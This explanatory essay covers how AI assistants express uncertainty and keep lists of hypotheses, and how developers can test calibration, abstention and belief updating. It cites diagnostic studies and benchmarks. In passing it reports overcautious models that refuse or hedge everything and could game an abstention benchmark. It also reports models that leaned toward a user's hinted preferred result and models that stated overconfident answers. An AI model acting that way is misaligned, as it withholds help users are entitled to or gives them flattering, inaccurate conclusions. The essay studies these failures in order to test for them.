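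Expressing doubt helped most when the researchers, who knew the answers, added it only to wrong moves, which no real assistant can do. When the doubt followed the model's uncertainty instead, people accepted 7 percentage points fewer wrong moves than with the description alone, but also 19 points fewer correct ones. On these moves, the model's stated beliefs were no better than chance at separating right from wrong. Better wording can't fix that, so a developer should check that a model's probabilities are informative before training it to express them.

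Other ways of presenting doubt have had mixed effects. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more overall. Marking it on relations within the answer made them click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking the answer themselves. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining the AI's uncertainty did not change people's confidence in their decisions, which averaged 5.78 out of 7 with or without the explanation.

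### Clinicians who see an AI's list

A ranked list can lead experts to follow a wrong first entry. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

| GPT-4's output | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed a wrong first diagnosis |
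|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.)

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering others. The Berlin students who became more confident with an incomplete checklist may have made the same mistake. Step-by-step reasoning gives doctors something to check, much as the description of the puzzle piece did.

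But GPT-4 was also less accurate when it wrote lists. Its first answer was right in 65% of cases, compared with 80% when it wrote out its reasoning. When GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the radiologists with lists did about as well as those with reasoning (96% and 94%). But that comparison leaves out the cases where the format could have mattered most, and radiologists with reasoning still did better in an analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors. So the trial is fairly good evidence for showing reasons, but weaker evidence that lists themselves do harm.

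Lists help doctors think of more possibilities. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) gave 20 clinicians difficult published cases and either search tools or search tools plus an early version of AMIE. The clinicians' top ten included the correct diagnosis in 52% of cases with AMIE and 44% with search alone. They ranked it first in about 25% of cases with AMIE and 24% without. AMIE alone did better on both measures, at 59% and 29%. So the clinicians added good ideas from AMIE to their lists but were hardly better at choosing among them.

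This benefit may not reach patients. In *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025), emergency doctors at four Swiss hospitals used a program that suggests possible diagnoses during some periods and not others. Among 1,204 patients, 18% had a sign of possible diagnostic trouble within two weeks, such as a changed diagnosis or an unplanned return for care, whether or not the doctors had used the program. The program was not a modern language model, so a better program might help more.

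AI advice can also lead to extra tests. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes an experiment on strep throat in which AI support improved predictions. But the testing rate was 0.45 or 0.51, depending on the kind of explanation the AI gave, compared with 0.30 under a standard scoring rule.

People can anchor on a single answer even when they see no alternatives. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists who saw one suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

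There is some evidence on the other side. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, in which researchers couldn't distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from other doctors' notes. This suggests that the doctors didn't simply copy the chatbot's assessments, though the result would be the same if they had ignored them.

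### Why training favours confident wording

Developers often train an assistant on people's choices between pairs of replies. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices, and its scores become the reward. In the most common version, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one reply to the other.

Suppose two replies both blame the release, but one adds "probably", and raters choose the more confident one 60% of the time. That gives the confident reply odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If the usual penalty for drifting from the original model has a weight of β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the original odds of the confident wording by 1.5^(1/β), or about 58. A slight preference among raters can therefore remove nearly every "probably", including the justified ones.

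Raters may well prefer confident answers. In the screenshot experiment, people who didn't yet know whether an answer was correct thought slightly better of it if it was marked as high confidence, and raters often don't know either. Poelitz and colleagues cite an argument by Zhou and others that training on human feedback penalises expressions of uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises related findings that models tend to put decisiveness ahead of expressing doubt and that, in one study, their stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94%, however good the explanations were. None of this separates the effect of human ratings from that of the rest of training.

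A model may have useful doubts that its ordinary wording doesn't express. In the full set of puzzle games, GPT-4.1 chose the right piece 53% of the time, but it assigned its choices an average probability of 97%. When the researchers separately asked it how likely each piece was, its average confidence in its choice was 55%, much closer to its accuracy. These estimates still only modestly distinguished right choices from wrong ones.

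Developers have tried to make wording match confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes *Faithful Uncertainty Tuning*, a fine-tuning method by Eikema and others that improved the calibration of models' hedges. The Brier-score reward instead trains a model to state its confidence as a number, which a program could then convert to a word from a fixed scale. Developers would still need to check the number against outcomes. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness.

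Developers could also tell raters the correct answer before they compare replies, so that they don't choose confident errors. Simply rewarding doubtful wording would be a mistake, because a model could earn that reward by hedging everything and never committing to an answer, like the models that ended up refusing to answer.

### What the developers' specifications ask for

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, includes expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from an assistant's mistakes. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, outlines the February 2025 version. In that version, "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" were guidelines, the level of rule that is easiest to override, while avoiding factual errors was a stronger, user-level rule. A shop owner who asks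 for a one-line answer could therefore reasonably get one with few qualifications.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes guidance to express calibrated confidence and avoid needless caveats and deliberate vagueness. Both companies' documents are compatible with the rule above for replies, but neither specifies how many explanations a model should show.

### Showing the list or keeping it back

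The main argument for showing the whole list by default is that users can only check explanations they can see. The shop owner may know that the payment provider had an outage last night, but may not think to say so unless the assistant mentions the provider. A visible list also lets a colleague notice that an explanation is missing. In McDuff and colleagues' study, clinicians using AMIE added the correct diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases and dropped it in only 11.

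The case for leaving out alternatives is that a list takes time to read, can look complete when it isn't, and may give weak explanations more attention than they deserve. The maze experiment suggests that the list may also not be what drove the answer.

A compromise is to keep the ledger out of the reply but let the user open it or ask what else the assistant considered. Users can then check the alternatives, though many won't. Some people Warren and colleagues interviewed said even clicking through to a source could feel like too much effort. The reply itself should therefore still include any alternative that affects the user's next step.

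For most users, the short reply with an optional ledger seems the better default. Experts making their own diagnosis have more use for a full list, particularly early on. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctors formed their first hypotheses, but hardly helped afterwards. The list should end with the catch-all so that it doesn't look complete.

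## Testing the trained model

Training a model not to commit to a hypothesis too early can leave it unable to commit at all, so tests should fail both a model that always names a cause and one that never does. Because no single score can do this for a whole conversation, a developer needs separate tests for the final decision, the list of hypotheses at each turn and the consistency of the model's beliefs.

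### Pairs of cases with and without an answer

The tester starts by writing two versions of each case. In the first, the evidence establishes the cause. The second replaces the deciding fact with an uninformative one of about the same length and keeps everything else the same. In the checkout case, the first version might report that the failures stopped when engineers undid the release and returned when they restored it. The second might report only that the engineers held a meeting about the release. A good model identifies the cause in the first version and keeps the competing hypotheses open in the second.

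The table shows how three models would score on 50 such pairs, with balanced accuracy again the average of the two success rates.

| Model | Closed, of 50 resolvable cases | Left open, of 50 unresolvable cases | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always closes | 50 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 50% |
| Never closes | 0 (0%) | 50 (100%) | 50% |
| Trained model | 40 (80%) | 42 (84%) | 82% |

Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on resolvable and unresolvable cases, matters most when the two groups differ in size. With 90 resolvable cases and 10 unresolvable ones, a model that always settles on one hypothesis is right to do so 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

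A score of 82% on 50 pairs has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, so the test can't distinguish this model from one that scores 78%. Four times as many pairs would halve the margin.

Pairs also allow a stricter score, the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right. A model that always closes or never closes would score zero. The trained model would score between 64% and 80%, depending on how many of its mistakes fall in the same pairs.

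The test should score more than whether the model settles on one hypothesis. A resolvable case should count as passed only if the reply identifies the right cause, and an unresolvable case only if the reply specifies what evidence is missing or what to check next. Otherwise a model could pass half the test just by listing possibilities.

Overall accuracy can hide a model's failure to adjust when the rule for interpreting missing information changes. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) presents 320 scenarios in three versions each, with the same facts but different stated rules for whether missing information counts as unknown or false. In 128 scenarios, the answer is the same under every rule. A program that always applies one rule therefore gets 70% of all the answers right, but it never gets all three versions right in the other 192 scenarios. Mistral Medium 3.5 got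 96% of all the answers right, but it got all three versions right in only 78% of those 192.

### Existing tests of holding back

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 questions from 20 datasets that a model shouldn't answer definitively. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows.

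The researchers tested 20 models, all now old. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer in the final reply. In a family of models with saved copies from each stage of training, abstention also got worse after RLVR. This fits the earlier argument about rewards that give nothing for abstaining, though the researchers offer that explanation only as a hypothesis.

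AbstentionBench is a useful outside check on a trained model, but an evasive model could do well on it. Its main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, so a model that refuses everything scores 100%. AbstentionBench also reports how many abstentions were justified, which would expose such a model. Its definition of abstention includes replies that express uncertainty or add caveats, so some hedges count as successes.

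Paired cases avoid the first problem. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. None of the titles shown contains the phrase. The answer is no if the titles come from the official index of all the papers, but unknown if they are the top 20 results of a keyword search.

The researchers built 2,500 pairs this way, and both members of each pair have the same question and observed facts. They first gave three models the rule for choosing between "no" and "unknown", then added an instruction to default to "unknown". The table shows the results before and after they added that instruction.

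| Model | Unwarranted "no" | Unwarranted "unknown" | Balanced accuracy | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.9% → 13.0% | 13.2% → 30.6% | 79.9% → 78.2% | 60.0% → 56.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.3% → 12.1% | 19.6% → 21.7% | 83.5% → 83.1% | 67.1% → 66.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 44.6% → 31.0% | 5.4% → 6.8% | 75.0% → 81.1% | 50.5% → 62.3% |

The instruction replaced one kind of error with another in Qwen, but it helped Gemma, which had been answering "no" far too readily. A developer who counted only unwarranted "no" answers would have considered the instruction a success with all three models.

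The same mistake can affect what an assistant does. When Belardinelli and colleagues turned their questions into decisions, five of the six models asked for more information in 21% to 46% of the cases where the record already justified a refusal.

### Measures for each turn

Testing only a model's final answer can miss a poor list of hypotheses. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports a study of 21 models on 29 patient cases. With complete information, the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

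The tester should therefore record, after every message, whether the true explanation is on the list, where it ranks and how accurate the stated probabilities are. The table scores the four-message ledger from the earlier example, assuming the nightly backup caused the checkout failures. The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors across all entries, so it runs from 0 to 2. The catch-all counts as the true entry until the backup is on the list.

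| After message | Backup on the list | Rank | Probability of the true entry | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | None | 0.05 | 1.27 |
| 2 | No | None | 0.07 | 1.17 |
| 3 | No | None | 0.06 | 1.26 |
| 4 | Yes | Third | 0.25 | 0.79 |

An even split between the five entries would have scored 0.80, so after four messages the assistant has done barely better than that. It may still have reasoned well, because the owner had said little that pointed to a backup. The tester should average the assistant's scores over many cases and, where possible, compare them with the scores of a program that applies Bayes' rule to the same evidence.

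The *turn of commitment* is the first turn at which the model states or acts on one explanation as settled. The tester marks in advance when the evidence becomes sufficient. If that is message five, a model that commits at message two is three turns early. The tester should average early and late commitments separately so that they don't cancel out. Conversations in which the model never commits should also be counted separately, because the medical models that waited longest also left many cases unanswered.

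To measure *recovery*, the tester gives the model a misleading first clue, followed later by strong evidence for the true cause, and runs the same conversation without the clue for comparison. The tester records how many turns the true cause takes to reach the top of the list, and how often it never does. The model's first move towards the wrong explanation shouldn't count against it, because a clue that happens to mislead is still evidence, as Norman argued about the medical students in the Emirates.

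### How far one finding should move a hypothesis

Medical schools test single updates with *script concordance testing*. The examinee reads a short case and a hypothesis, then learns one new fact and rates how it changes the hypothesis, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). The score reflects how closely the answers agree with those of a panel of experts (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008, *Script Concordance Tests*).

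A checkout version could use a faulty release as the hypothesis. The news that older versions of the app also fail should then get about −2, and the news that customers are annoyed should get 0.

McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 750 medical questions of this kind. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists some of the scores, including 67.8% for OpenAI's o3, 63.9% for GPT-4o and 52.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reasoning models matched or beat medical students on several of the exams but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

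These models are also old, so the pattern of their errors is more useful than their scores. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that they chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that they treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. An assistant with this fault would reorder its list after every remark the shop owner made. A test should therefore include many facts that shouldn't change the list.

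*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to whole lists of diagnoses. In 194 emergency-room cases, eight models rated how each new finding affected three to five possible diagnoses, then ranked the diagnoses again. The ratings were scored on agreement with the physicians' consensus, with small penalties for near misses and large ones for moving in the wrong direction. The models scored 0.54 to 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Extra reasoning made no reliable difference to GPT-5.2 and made Claude Sonnet 4.5's rankings slightly worse.

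The physicians agreed on a rating only 52.6% of the time, so a tester shouldn't require a model to match their ratings exactly. One check that needs no answer key is whether a diagnosis moves up the model's list when the model rates a finding as making it more likely. GPT-5.2's rankings always moved in the direction of its ratings, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's did so 97% of the time without extra reasoning and 87% with it.

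### Order, framing and predictable drift

The order of the evidence doesn't matter under Bayes' rule, so the tester can shuffle the user's messages and compare the model's final probabilities. A simple way to measure the change is to add up the absolute differences between each explanation's two probabilities and halve the total. If one order gives three explanations probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and another gives them 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, the result is 0.15, which means that 15% of the probability has moved.

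A model's answers vary even when the input is identical, so the tester should run each order several times and count only differences between orders that exceed this variation. The messages also have to make sense in any order. In multiple-choice tests, the tester should shuffle the answer options too. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi et al., 2026) found that the order of the options affected models' answers, particularly those of smaller models and Grok 4.

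Another test keeps the evidence fixed and changes what the user seems to want. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) had 14 models analyse simulated data on hospital mergers, with and without hints about the desired result. Among the leading models, those that were most accurate without hints often changed their conclusions most when given hints. In the checkout example, the owner might add that a fault at the payment provider would be convenient because the provider would have to pay compensation, and the model's probabilities should stay the same.

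A good reasoner's beliefs also shouldn't drift in a direction that the current belief predicts. This is called the *martingale property*, and it means that the average of the possible future beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, equals the present belief. In the question about Tuesday's release, a yes has a probability of 0.45 and would raise the release's probability from 0.42 to 0.84, while a no has a probability of 0.55 and would lower it to 0.08. The weighted average is 0.45 × 0.84 + 0.55 × 0.08, or about 0.42. If the assistant expected its estimate to average 0.60 after hearing the answer, its estimate should already be 0.60.

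He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test that needs no correct answers. They fit a straight line to many cases:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error

The slope, M, is the score. A score of zero means the earlier belief doesn't predict the change. A positive score means the model tends to move further towards whatever it already favoured. With a score of 0.10, a belief of 0.8 would rise by 0.06 more than a belief of 0.2 at each step of reasoning.

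The researchers tested six models on forecasts, contested opinions and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. A separate model read each step of the reasoning and estimated the belief it expressed. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 setups. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. Prompting the models to think critically hardly changed the overall average. In forecasting, higher scores tended to go with worse Brier scores, so the score seems to measure something that matters for accuracy.

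The martingale score can't be used alone, because a model that never changes its mind scores exactly zero. The test also needs unselected cases, separate from those used to measure recovery, because if a tester deliberately chooses cases with misleading first clues, even a perfect reasoner's early beliefs will fall on average. The experiments covered only a model's own reasoning about a fixed question, so nobody has yet shown how well the score works when a user keeps supplying new facts.

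### How the tests themselves can mislead

**Guessable labels.** In the *Nautil* investigations, a rule based only on the source of a case did nearly as well as the best model. Wording can also reveal the answer. On Min and colleagues' pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 with step-by-step reasoning got both versions right every time when the text stated plainly whether a list was complete or partial, but only 15% of the time when it had to infer this from the kind of source. A test with only the plain wording would have made the model look perfect. Before using a test, a developer can have a simple program guess the labels from the type of case, its length and the first message. If the program does much better than chance, the test needs new pairs.

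Some labels are doubtful. In *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests judgments of how urgently patients need care, a physician reviewed 20 of the most ambiguous cases and agreed with the expert panel's middle rating in only six, but rated GPT-5.4's description of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 in every case. For cases like these, it makes more sense to grade how well the reply describes the uncertainty than whether it matches a single label.

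**Judge models.** A judge may favour replies in its own style, so a developer who uses one model both to write training examples and to grade the results could mistake imitation for improvement. Narrow yes-or-no questions leave less room for stylistic preference. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), judges from three model families each agreed with an expert on 93% to 95% of 552 yes-or-no criteria. That doesn't rule out favouritism, so it is sensible to use judges from different developers, as Warner and colleagues did for most of their open-ended tasks, and to have people check a sample.

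A judge's mistakes distort the results even when they are unbiased. The judge in AbstentionBench was right 88% of the time on a human-labelled sample. If it erred equally often in both directions, a model that abstained 90% of the time would appear to abstain about 80% of the time, and one that abstained 10% of the time would appear to abstain about 20% of the time. The measured gap between them would be about 60 points instead of 80.

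A model that plays the shop owner has all the facts, so it may mention the nightly backup before the assistant asks. The test then measures how well the assistant reads instead of how well it asks questions. To prevent this, the tester can mark which facts the simulated owner should volunteer and which it should give only in answer to a relevant question. The tester can check the setup by running a dummy assistant that replies only "Please go on". If the deciding fact still comes out, the simulated owner volunteers too much. The simulated owner should also answer "I don't know" to some questions, since real owners often don't know.

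An assistant that gives 20 possible faults a probability of 0.05 each will cover the true one whenever it is among the 20, but its Brier score will be 0.95 (lower is better). An assistant that gives the true cause 0.60 and three other causes 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 would score about 0.24. Coverage should therefore count only the first few entries, and the tester should report it with the Brier score. A judge's opinion of the list, as in HypoArena, can't replace these measures, because a long list can look thorough.

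### Which test reveals which failure

| Failure | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Names a cause whatever the evidence | Unresolvable versions of the paired cases |
| Never commits | Resolvable versions of the paired cases |
| Lists possibilities without helping the user | Check that open replies name the missing evidence or the next step |
| Leaves the true explanation off the list | Coverage of the first few entries after each message |
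| Pads the list | Brier score alongside coverage |
| States probabilities that are too high or too low | Brier score and calibration over many cases |
| Commits too early or too late | Turn of commitment compared with the turn when the evidence became sufficient |
| Stays with a wrong first guess | Recovery after a misleading first clue |
| Keeps moving towards what it already favours | Martingale score on unselected cases |
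| Treats every remark as important | Script concordance questions with a correct answer of 0 |
| Gives too much weight to early or late evidence | Same messages in a different order |
| Leans towards what the user hopes for | Same evidence with a hint about the desired answer |
| Decides from the type of case | Evidence removal, and balanced accuracy within each type |
| Writes a ledger but ignores it | Edited ledger with the conversation removed |
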